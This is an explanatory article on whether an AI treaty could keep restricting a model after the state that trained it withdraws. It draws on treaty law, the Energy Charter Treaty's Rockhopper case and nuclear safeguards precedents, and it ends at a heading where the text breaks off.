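# Restricting AI models after the state that trained them leaves a treaty

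## AI models, treaty withdrawal and the case for restrictions that outlast it

A post-exit restriction on an AI model is a limit on deploying, sharing or further training the model that still binds a state after it has left a treaty. The idea comes up in discussions of international agreements to limit AI development because a government could train a capable model while it was a member, then withdraw and use the model as it liked. No agreement of this kind is in force, so the question is whether negotiators could write a restriction that would work both legally and technically.

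### Models, weights and training

An AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. To train a model, a computer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), compares its predictions with the text that follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original training. It can add a skill or remove a behavior such as refusing dangerous requests. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without anyone copying the teacher's weights.

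Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether on a ministry's own computers or as a public service. Users of a public service see the model's answers but have no access to its weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The standard estimate is:

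training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about 4 more. Only active parameters count because many large models send each token through only part of the network. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms and any compute the developer used for experiments and failed runs, but it is good enough for rules that work in powers of ten.

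A hypothetical State A belongs to a treaty that limits training. It trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of which are active for any one token, on 2.7 trillion tokens. The formula puts the training compute at 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2.7 × 10^12), or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. State A records the model with the treaty body, which makes it a registered model. Two years later, State A gives notice that it is leaving the treaty.

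An official who multiplied by all 1 trillion parameters would get 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twenty times too high. But storage does depend on the full trillion. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 GB, which fits on a portable drive.

State A's training run is modest by the standards of the largest developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley estimates in its *Summary* of a draft treaty on superintelligence that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and State A used about a twelfth of that amount. But a strict treaty would push its members towards runs of about this size, and better data and methods let later developers get more out of the same computation.

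### Leaving a treaty

A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Withdrawal is the formal act by which a party ends its membership. Treaties that allow withdrawal usually set a notice period between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and the date the withdrawal takes effect. During that period, all of the state's treaty duties still apply. A survival clause keeps named duties in force after a party has left, much as a promise of confidentiality can still bind an employee after an employment contract ends. Such a clause is the natural legal form for restricting AI models after a state withdraws.

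*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for relaxing or leaving an agreement that caps training computation. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so parties that want to stay ahead need to be free of the cap within that time. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared in 2010.

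Finke is referring here to the parties' freedom to react to an outsider. The remaining states have a different interest, because the notice period may be the last time inspectors have a right to enter State A's facilities. Four months is not long to establish how many copies of a 1,000 GB file exist and who holds them. On that timetable, State A would leave the treaty about 28 months after it registered the model.

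### AI treaties in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the training of AI models. The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on computation. It also has exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity, where a state's most capable models are likely to be. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects these exemptions to weaken the convention further.

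The convention is also not yet in force. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, including every member of the G7, but ratification, which makes a signatory a party, has been much slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in September it was still the only one to have done so, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait, according to LexBlog. Even if enough signatories had ratified that September, it could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027.

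The other current talks are between Washington and Beijing, which in September 2026 announced a dialogue on AI, or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Both official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, plus a channel for reporting incidents. Before the next round, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel, but did not list a limit on training.

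Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no content or date for them. He has separately declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.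 The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a White House agreement on internal controls, and by 31 December 2026 each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place to monitor the safety of its models, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These are promises by companies to their own government, and they create no obligations between states.

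Nobody can yet study a real withdrawal from an AI treaty. The available material consists of older treaties in other fields, research on tracing models, and draft texts. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

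### Why a restriction might need to outlast membership

While State A is a member, the treaty can help it in two ways. Its rivals observe the same cap, so State A can train up to the limit without fear that they will overtake it. It may also get direct help, such as access to chips, shared safety research, or permission for a large training run that its neighbours would otherwise have treated as a threat. They tolerate the run because the treaty restricts what State A can do with the resulting model. When State A leaves, it keeps the model that these benefits helped it train, and unlike fuel, the model does not get used up. The precedent people usually have in mind is North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations does not accept as legitimate.

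The prospect of withdrawal also weakens trust long before any state leaves. If leaving the treaty frees a state's models from restriction, every member has some reason to train as close to the cap as it can and keep withdrawal as an option. The other members can see this, and will trust each registered model a little less. A restriction that continued after withdrawal would reduce the gain from leaving, which would also reduce suspicion among the remaining members.

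However, Finke argues that states will want a plausible way out of any AI agreement because their view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields, and that an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. A clause that takes away a departing state's use of its best models makes leaving less attractive. Some governments might refuse to join on those terms or, worse, might join and keep their most useful models off the register. The restriction is at least narrower than a ban on leaving, since State A may withdraw and then train whatever it likes, though it gives up free use of the models it trained under the rules.

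After it leaves the treaty, State A can train the same sort of model again. If it has 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly what a well-run Nvidia H100 achieves, it could repeat the 8 × 10^23 FLOP training run in about 23 days. Restricting the old model therefore causes very little delay if the state keeps its chips, data and engineers. The delay is longer if the treaty has kept chips scarce, or if the model depended on data and assistance that State A cannot get a second time.

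A model file also loses value as it ages. As Finke observes, a cap on computation does not stop progress, because training data and algorithms keep improving, and a model that is 28 months old on the day of exit may already be well behind what the same computation could produce by then. The case for a post-exit restriction is therefore strongest where the rest of the treaty is also strong, especially its control of chips.

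### The argument in six premises

A restriction will change what State A does after it leaves the treaty only if six conditions hold. The first two would be enough to make a breach unlawful, which has some value because it gives other states a ground for complaint. The other four determine whether State A has any practical reason to comply.

1. A state can bind itself in advance to duties that outlast membership. State A would accept the survival clause when it joined, and the clause would have to hold against a later government that had rejected the rest of the treaty.

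2. Drafters can define the covered models and acts. A covered model is one to which the restriction applies. The registered model is the easy case. A model that was half trained when State A gave notice is harder, and so is one that State A should have registered and did not. The acts need definition too, since "deployment" could mean a chatbot with millions of users or one analyst's queries on a government server.

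3. Investigators can recognise a covered model. Some years after the exit, they may come across a file of about 1,000 GB under an unfamiliar name, or an online service that gives them answers and no access to the weights. They would have to show that the model behind it is the registered one.

4. The restriction can reach modified versions and imitations. Fine-tuning State A's model on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, one part in 27,000 of the original computation, and the resulting file no longer matches the registered one byte for byte. A clause that covered only exact copies would be trivially easy to escape. Distillation is harder still to cover, because the student need not share any weights with its teacher.

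5. Other states can notice breaches after the inspectors have left. They would probably notice a public release within days. Quiet use inside a military network is another matter, and it may well be the use that they fear most.

6. A breach would cost the state more than the model is worth to it. Let V be what State A gains from breaking the restriction, C what it loses if others find out, and p the chance that they do. If State A simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, the restriction deters it only when p × C is greater than V. If others would notice one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. Finke assumes that the parties have no means of switching off one another's AI hardware, and concludes that the main thing holding great powers to an agreement would then be the damage a violation does to their reputation. A state that has just walked out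 of the treaty may have written off part of that reputation already.

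## Whether a state can stay bound after it leaves a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules for leaving treaties. Many of them are defaults, which apply only where a particular treaty has no rule of its own. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although it accepts much of the text as customary law, which binds states through settled practice. The first premise, that a state can bind itself in advance to duties that outlast membership, depends mostly on Articles 54, 62 and 70.

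### What a departing state still owes

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if every party consents. Nearly all treaties provide some way to leave. Helfer (2019) writes in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that a state can usually leave by announcing its decision and waiting out a notice period, often six months or a year, and that most notices give no reasons. If an AI treaty had no exit article, Article 56 would bar states from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to leave. A state relying on either exception would have to give twelve months' notice.

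Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty is free of any obligation "further to perform the treaty" from the day its withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that carrying out the treaty had already created. Both rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", so a treaty can include a survival clause that keeps some duties in force after a state leaves. If State A ratifies a treaty under which its duties over registered models continue for ten years after exit, it remains bound by those duties for that period.

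If the drafters forgot the clause or could not agree on one, the remaining members might still argue that the limit on State A's model is a legal situation that existed before the exit. State A got permission for its training run on condition that it kept the resulting model to certain uses. It cannot return the permission, so the condition should stand too, just as a buyer who has taken delivery still owes the price after the contract ends.

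State A's lawyers would answer that a state must keep a model undeployed every day, and that Article 70 releases a departing party from this kind of further performance. On their reading, only matters complete before the exit survive. For example, if State A had unlawfully deployed the model a month before it left, it would still owe reparation for that month. They would add that the release would mean very little if every limit on something made during membership survived automatically.

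The lawyers' reading fits the text better, and a treaty without an express clause would probably leave State A free to use the model after withdrawing. Withdrawal is less likely to undo acts State A has already completed. If State A had given the treaty body a copy of the weights, or a technical record for recognising the model, the body could presumably keep it, even though State A's promise not to use the model had lapsed.

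A state could still challenge an express clause under Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. It can invoke such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the duties still to be performed. It cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused. Finke thinks a likely case in an AI agreement is that an outsider gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have.

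That would be a serious argument against a cap on training. It is much weaker against a post-exit restriction, because State A can train a new model to meet the threat, and its duty to leave the old ones alone has not grown. Drafters could weaken the argument further by stating in the treaty that they expect AI to advance quickly among members and non-members, which would make it hard to call such a change unforeseen.

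Article 62 is also slow. The state must notify the others of its claim and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects and the dispute isn't settled within twelve months, either side can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. Courts rarely accept such claims. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use one to get out of a treaty on building dams on the Danube.

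### The Energy Charter Treaty and Italy's exit

Survival clauses are common in investment treaties, in which states promise to treat one another's investors fairly and to compensate them for seized property. The promise would give little protection to a company building a power station if the host state could cancel it at a year's notice. Under Article 47 of the 1994 *Energy Charter Treaty*, a party can give notice of withdrawal only after five years of membership, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The treaty then continues to apply for 20 years to investments that existed on the day of exit.

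That includes investments made during the notice period, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Withdrawing from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2022) points out. An AI treaty would need the same rule, or State A could give notice and spend its last months as a member training a model that no clause restricted.

Wolters Kluwer's *What's New with the Energy Charter Treaty?* traces Italy's decision to leave to the budget law of December 2014, in which Italy expected to save €450,000 in payments to the treaty's secretariat from 2016. Italy gave notice on 31 December 2014 and ceased to be a party on 1 January 2016, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty*. The 20 years therefore run until the start of 2036.

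In August 2014, Rockhopper, a British oil company, paid about €36 million for the companies developing Ombrina Mare, an oil and gas field in the Adriatic. These companies held an exploration permit and had applied for permission to begin production. Italy had banned drilling within 12 miles of the coast in 2010 but exempted pending applications in 2012. A 2015 law removed the exemption, and on 29 January 2016, four weeks after Italy left the treaty, the ministry rejected Rockhopper's application.

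The company filed a claim in April 2017 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body in the World Bank Group. The case summary *Rockhopper Exploration Plc v. Italian Republic* records that on 23 August 2022 the tribunal found that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the company's investment and awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. The award is over 400 times the amount Italy had left the treaty to save each year.

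Italy never had to pay that award. It applied for annulment in October 2022, and a three-member committee annulled the whole award in ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* (2025), dated 2 June, because the arbitrator Rockhopper had appointed had not disclosed that Italy once prosecuted him. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, explains that the committee treated this as a defect in how the tribunal was formed. The committee did not find that Italy's duties had ended when it left the treaty.

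Rockhopper filed a new request for arbitration that September, according to AJ Bell's *Rockhopper Exploration swings to loss after 2025 arbitration blow*. It had also insured itself against annulment, and IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) puts the payout at €31 million. In April 2026 IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* reported that a new tribunal was in place under Meg Kinnear, a former head of ICSID. Italy was therefore back in arbitration over a treaty it had left more than ten years earlier. Proskauer, a law firm, counts at least seven claims that investors have filed against Italy since it left.

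The clause has not stopped other states from leaving. The Dutch register lists nine more departures between 2023 and 2025, including France, Germany and Spain. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *All News* (2026) reports six more notices between March and October 2026, the latest from Sweden. The clause has only made leaving more burdensome, which is about the most anyone could expect of a similar clause for AI models.

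### How EU states switched the clause off among themselves

In 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Komstroy* that an investor from one member state cannot use Article 26, the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration article, against another member state. On 18 February 2026 the EU and 26 of its 27 members, all except Hungary, signed an agreement that builds on the ruling. The *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), as printed by Transnational Dispute Management, declares that Article 26 never allowed such claims and that Article 47(3) therefore has no legal effect between EU states, even for those that had already left the treaty.

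The agreement entered into force on 25 June 2026, after Sweden and Germany ratified it. France and Bulgaria followed over the summer. In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the agreement (2026) still listed Italy as a signatory that had not ratified it.

The agreement may not help Italy against Rockhopper even if Italy ratifies it. It covers investors from member states, but Rockhopper's parent company is British and the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. Arbitrators may also reject the agreement's reasoning. In 2019 the first Rockhopper tribunal refused to give effect to an earlier declaration by member states because it found that Italy's reading of the declaration would have amounted to an amendment or a reservation, which the treaty did not allow.

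States friendly to State A might try something similar by declaring that the restriction on its models did not apply between them. But two states can waive investment protection between themselves without affecting others, whereas lifting a limit on a model affects every party. Germany can give up its investors' claims against Italy and leave Japanese investors no worse off, but a model that State A deploys with Germany's consent could also be used against Japan. Article 58 of the Vienna Convention already bars some parties from suspending a treaty among themselves if this would affect the rights of the others, and drafters could expressly ban such declarations.

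### Who could bring a claim over a model

The Energy Charter clause matters to governments because a company with a large financial interest can enforce it. An investor that wins an award can ask courts in other countries to seize the state's commercial property. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Energy Charter Treaty member states sign declaration and initial inter se agreement* lists protection from such enforcement actions as one reason for the EU agreement.

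If State A deploys a registered model after leaving, no one suffers a loss like Rockhopper's. The harm is mostly to the security of other states, and it is spread among all of them. Those states could bring a claim only if State A's consent to a tribunal had survived its exit along with the restriction. The EU agreement shows why that consent matters. Its signatories first denied that investors could go to arbitration at all, which left the survival clause with nothing to preserve. A drafter could cause the same problem by accident if the restriction continues after exit but the article on disputes lapses.

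A treaty could also let private developers in the remaining states claim compensation from a state that breaks its post-exit duties, because they will have lost business by staying under the cap. They would then watch State A closely, as Rockhopper watched Italy. But their losses would be much harder to prove than the value of an oil field, so the treaty would probably have to set a fixed sum in advance.

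State A could also deposit money with a neutral holder before it begins a large training run, and forfeit it if a tribunal finds a breach. No one would then have to pursue State A's assets around the world. The deposit would do less to deter a great power that wanted the model for its armed forces, since no finance ministry is likely to deposit enough to outweigh a military advantage.

### Three legal forms

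The simplest way to keep a state bound after it leaves is a clause in the treaty itself. Every member accepts the same duty at the same moment, and Article 70 plainly allows it. A short clause might provide that withdrawal on any ground does not end a party's duties over models that it had registered, or should have registered, by the date of exit. Those duties would continue for a fixed number of years, together with the articles on inspection and disputes. The weakness is that the restriction depends entirely on one treaty. If State A's departure led the other members to drop the cap and abandon the treaty, State A could fairly argue that the restriction no longer served any purpose.

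State A could sign a separate agreement with the treaty body as a condition of permission for a training run, and that agreement would stay in force if State A left the main treaty. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, has proposed the same approach for nuclear inspections. The separate agreement's exit terms have to be stricter than the main treaty's, or State A will leave both on the same day. Drafters could omit an exit article and rely on the presumption against withdrawal in Article 56, but expressly ruling out withdrawal for a fixed term would be safer. A separate agreement would require a second negotiation and, in many countries, a second ratification.

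Neither form binds the company that may hold the weights. A treaty is an agreement between states, and in most countries a private developer has no duties under it until the legislature makes it national law. Rockhopper could sue because states had agreed to give investors rights, which is easier than imposing duties on them. If a developer in State A published a registered model the day after the exit, State A would be in breach only if the clause required it to prevent releases by private developers as well as to make none itself.

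The third form is therefore national law, backed by contracts with developers. Helfer explains that a statute can outlast the treaty it implements, because in most countries the executive cannot repeal legislation by itself, though it may be able to leave a treaty by itself. This nearly happened in South Africa, whose government gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC) but withdrew the notice after a South African court held it unconstitutional. Had the government defied that ruling, South Africa would have ceased to be a party a year after the notice, while its own statute on the ICC remained in force.

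Some statutes contain what Helfer calls a "self-destruct" clause, which repeals them when the treaty ends. The American law implementing the free trade agreement with South Korea has one. A statute on registered models would have to leave out such a clause.

The developer could sign a contract with the treaty body, or with a foreign chip supplier, promising to keep a registered model within the agreed limits. If foreign law governs the contract and disputes go to arbitration abroad, State A's parliament cannot simply cancel it, and a court elsewhere could enforce an award against the developer's foreign assets. But State A can order the developer to hand over the weights, and if a defence ministry trained the model itself, there may be no outside developer to bind. Contracts are therefore most useful against commercial release, and only the first two forms apply to the government's own use.

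### Repeal and "supreme interests"

A later government may repeal the national law, and with a secure majority it could do so within days. Only 43 of the 190 written constitutions in Helfer's count have provisions on leaving or ending treaties. In authoritarian states, Helfer expects the executive to decide on withdrawal whatever the formal rules are. A statute therefore mainly restrains governments that answer to a parliament and courts, and the rivals of those governments will notice that they are getting the better guarantee.

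Repeal is at least public, so it warns other states, which a secret order would not. It also does not cancel a duty under international law. A state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty, so if State A has also accepted a survival clause, it will be in breach as soon as someone deploys the model after the repeal.

A harder objection comes from arms control. Under Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, conclude that the departing state judges its own grounds, and that the Council may review them but cannot veto the withdrawal. An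 AI treaty would probably borrow this wording. If so, it seems odd to let a country whose survival is at stake leave the whole treaty but still forbid it to use the one model that could help it.

Article X gives a legal right to withdraw, and the consequences of withdrawal depend on the rest of the text. The Energy Charter Treaty also gives a right to withdraw, in the same article as its 20-year clause. Drafters should say expressly that the restriction survives a withdrawal for supreme interests, because State A will otherwise claim that such a withdrawal is an exception.

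The objection still mostly holds in political terms. Soviet negotiators argued that a state always has a sovereign right to leave a treaty, even if the text does not mention it, and a government that holds this view is unlikely to feel bound by a survival clause in an emergency.

Drafters could respond with a narrower exception. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Egypt proposed that a state be allowed to withdraw if other parties violated the treaty or a third state supplied nuclear weapons to another, rather than at its own discretion. Negotiators did not adopt the proposal, but it would suit a survival clause. State A would regain free use of its models if a tribunal found that the remaining members had broken the cap, but it could not release itself by declaring an emergency.

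### Whether a hard exit would keep states out

Finke proposes four criteria for judging rules on when to relax an AI agreement. In order of importance, they are accuracy (whether a rule tracks the real level of danger), preserving sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke ranks them by qualitative judgment, assuming that governments regard AI as about as dangerous as they regarded nuclear war in the 1960s, and expects sovereignty to matter less to governments that fear AI more. Finke cites the 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau on withdrawal terms as an incentive to join. On that view, an easy exit makes a treaty more attractive to hesitant states, and a survival clause weakens that incentive.

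The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this. Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for an unpredictable future, particularly if NATO might dissolve. Nielsen and Simpson describe the withdrawal clause as partly a concession to them. The United States also said it needed the clause to get the treaty through the Senate.

The Energy Charter Treaty, however, had 49 ratifications by 2016 despite its 20-year clause. Many of the governments that ratified it probably expected the clause to protect their own companies abroad and gave little thought to being sued at home. Under an AI treaty, each member would similarly give up some future use of its own models in return for the same promise from its rivals. But the state whose membership matters most is the one that expects to have the best models, and it would gain less from this exchange.

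Negotiators can reduce what a state gives up by shortening the term. The Energy Charter's members have done this. Under amended rules that Aceris Law describes, existing energy investments in the EU keep their protection for at most ten more years, and not beyond the end of 2040. AI models go out of date much faster than power stations. State A's model would be 28 months old at exit, so a five-year clause, a quarter of the length Italy accepted, would restrict it until it was more than seven years old.

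## Nuclear material and personal data that stay restricted after exit

A survival clause binds a state because it used to be a member. Negotiators can also attach a restriction to a particular thing, so that the restriction lasts as long as the thing does, even if the state leaves the treaty. Exporters of nuclear equipment have used such restrictions since the 1960s, and the EU does something similar with personal data.

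### Safeguards on a country and safeguards on an item

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material, whether imported or produced domestically.

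Goldschmidt (2015), in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, points out that these safeguards lapse automatically when a state leaves the treaty, and that the model agreement has no provision for what happens to the material afterwards. A state could stockpile enriched uranium under inspection, give three months' notice, and then make weapons from it without breaking any treaty. Fox (2014), in *NPT Cluster 3*, a US statement to the treaty's members, was slightly more cautious, saying that the safeguards agreement "would normally terminate" on withdrawal and that inspections would stop unless the state had another agreement in place.

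An older type of safeguards agreement covers particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel, and does not depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), usually called INFCIRC/66, sets out the standard terms. Safeguards on nuclear material end when the state returns it to the supplier, uses it up, or dilutes it until it has no relevant use. They also end if the material becomes "practicably irrecoverable", or if the state places equivalent material under safeguards instead. The terms do not list leaving the treaty as a reason to end safeguards.

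Goldschmidt describes these agreements as ending only when the items are gone or useless, but the circular also allows safeguards to end when the agreement itself expires. How long safeguards last under an item-specific agreement therefore depends on its duration clause. The main exporters knew this, and in January 1978, 15 governments sent the agency common export guidelines, printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). They agreed to sell listed items only under safeguards whose duration met a separate IAEA standard.

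A state can also put its own facilities under an item-specific agreement, even if no exporter requires it. State A could do the same with a model it trained alone.

### Material made from safeguarded material

A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in weapons, so restricting only the uranium would miss the main danger. INFCIRC/66 safeguards also cover whatever a state produces from safeguarded material, or produces, processes or uses in a safeguarded plant.

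Safeguards can extend through several steps of production. Suppose a country burns its own uranium in an imported reactor that is under safeguards. The plutonium this produces comes under safeguards because of the reactor. If the country then uses that plutonium to fuel a second reactor that it built itself, safeguards also cover the new plutonium produced from that fuel.

The IAEA's 1968 circular limits the effect when a state mixes fuels in a reactor that is not itself under safeguards. Inspectors work out the safeguarded share of the fissionable isotopes, the atoms that can sustain a chain reaction:

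safeguarded share = fissionable isotopes in safeguarded fuel ÷ fissionable isotopes in all the fuel

If safeguarded isotopes make up less than 30% of the total, safeguards cover the same percentage of the plutonium produced. At 30% or above, they cover all of it. With 200 kg of safeguarded isotopes in a total of 1,000 kg, for example, safeguards would cover a fifth of the new plutonium, but with 400 kg they would cover all of it. Small amounts can also be exempted, including plutonium from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year.

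The swap rule is useful because one kilogram of uranium is as good as another of the same enrichment. If the agency agrees, a state can free a batch from safeguards by offering a replacement. The replacement must be the same element, contain at least as much fissionable material by weight, and have a similar or higher concentration. The agency then safeguards as much material as before.

Models are not interchangeable in this way. If State A offered to restrict a newer model in return for free use of its registered one, the other states would have to decide whether the two were equally dangerous, and no simple physical measurement, such as weight, would settle that.

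### Plants built from transferred designs

An exporter that sells a uranium enrichment plant also teaches the buyer how to build another. The buyer's engineers can copy the design, change some details and claim it as their own, and the exporter may never be able to prove they copied it.

The 1978 guidelines dealt with this by making proof unnecessary. Buyers of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology were to accept safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that they built during an agreed period. The exporters defined the type broadly, by physical or chemical process, so if a country bought a gas centrifuge plant, every other gas centrifuge plant there counted as the same type.

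The agreed period was at least 20 years after the first such plant began operating. During that time, any plant of the same type would fall under a "conclusive presumption" that it used the transferred technology, meaning that nobody could legally disprove it. If an imported centrifuge plant started up in 1980, a second centrifuge plant that opened in 1995 would come under safeguards even if local engineers had designed every part of it.

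Safeguards on the plants continued after 20 years. The exporter could still identify a later plant as a copy, but it could no longer rely on the presumption.

The guidelines' terms bound a buyer only if the exporter wrote them into an agreement with it. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland told the IAEA that they did not yet have the laws to apply the technology rules in full.

A similar presumption for AI would spare investigators a difficult technical argument. The treaty could provide that any model of the same type that State A deployed within five years of leaving counts as a version of the registered one. But large language models share much of their design, so "the same type" could easily include everything State A trained afterwards. State A would then lose its freedom to train new models, which the restriction was supposed to leave intact.

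A presumption that State A could rebut would be fairer. State A would clear a new model by showing inspectors the training records, and if it refused, the presumption would stand. State A would also want something in return. Nuclear buyers accepted the 20-year rule because they wanted the plant, and State A might accept the presumption in exchange for permission for a large training run or access to chips.

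### North Korea and Resolution 1718

North Korea first announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the discovery of undeclared plutonium work. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, after US officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, North Korea revived the 1993 notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

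Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state until 2021, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China kept the UN Security Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test, more than three years after the country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Council adopted Resolution 1718 in October 2006, within a week of the test, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on all UN members. The resolution demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and required it to give up its nuclear weapons and comply with the duties of a treaty member and the terms of its old safeguards agreement.

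The Council had therefore reimposed the duties a state had renounced, without needing that state's consent. North Korea ignored the order and tested more weapons, although the Council kept tightening sanctions until 2017.

The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Ford describes how officials at treaty conferences kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a party and throwing it away would have implied that it had left.

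An AI treaty could not rely on the Council in the cases that matter most, because the United States and China can each veto any attempt to bind themselves or a country they choose to protect. The notice period is easier to fix, because drafters can require a state that suspends its withdrawal to start the period again from the first day.

### Attempts to close the gap

Since 2003, governments have made several proposals to keep a departing state's nuclear items in peaceful use. The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a paper for that year's treaty conference, proposed that everything a state had developed for peaceful purposes should stay restricted to those purposes and remain under safeguards. But the state would have to stop using any items from abroad, which would be frozen until they were dismantled or sent back.

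*No Easy Out* (Cirincione 2005) reports that the United States took a similar position at the same conference, arguing that a state should not keep the benefits it acquired as a member after it leaves. That is also the main argument for restricting State A's model. Under the EU's approach, the restriction would be stricter if other members had supplied chips or data for the training run.

The Security Council took up part of the idea in Resolution 1887 in 2009. The resolution urges exporters to make buyers agree in advance that, if their safeguards agreement ends, safeguards will continue on the items supplied and on any weapons-usable material produced with them. Goldschmidt notes that the resolution is not legally binding because the Council did not adopt it under Chapter VII. The resolution also doesn't cover anything a country produces without foreign supplies. Ford considers it the only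 action that resulted from the governments' proposals.

Resolution 1887 leaves out home-made items, but it covers plutonium from an imported reactor even if the uranium was local. State A may well have trained its model on imported chips, which would make the model more like that plutonium than a home-made item. A country that exports AI chips could similarly require that any model the buyer trains on them stay restricted if the buyer leaves the AI treaty. The few countries that control advanced chip production could do this without waiting for every treaty member to agree. It would not work on a state that makes its own chips.

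The nuclear exporters, now organised as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, have also changed their rules. Under the guidelines that the IAEA (2006) circulated, a buyer and seller should arrange other checks if the agency can no longer apply safeguards. A buyer that refuses those checks should let the seller take back the items and anything derived from them. Goldschmidt quotes a stronger rule from the June 2013 edition, which says exporters should not authorise the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants unless the buyer has promised "effective safeguards in perpetuity".

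Officials told Goldschmidt they meant to apply the 2013 rule by having the buyer promise to sign an item-specific agreement if its comprehensive one ever ended. If the buyer did not sign, the seller could demand its equipment back or send its own inspectors. Goldschmidt thinks this is unrealistic, and he is surely right, because a government that has just expelled the IAEA's inspectors is unlikely to sign a new agreement with the agency or admit the seller's inspectors.

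### Goldschmidt's proposal

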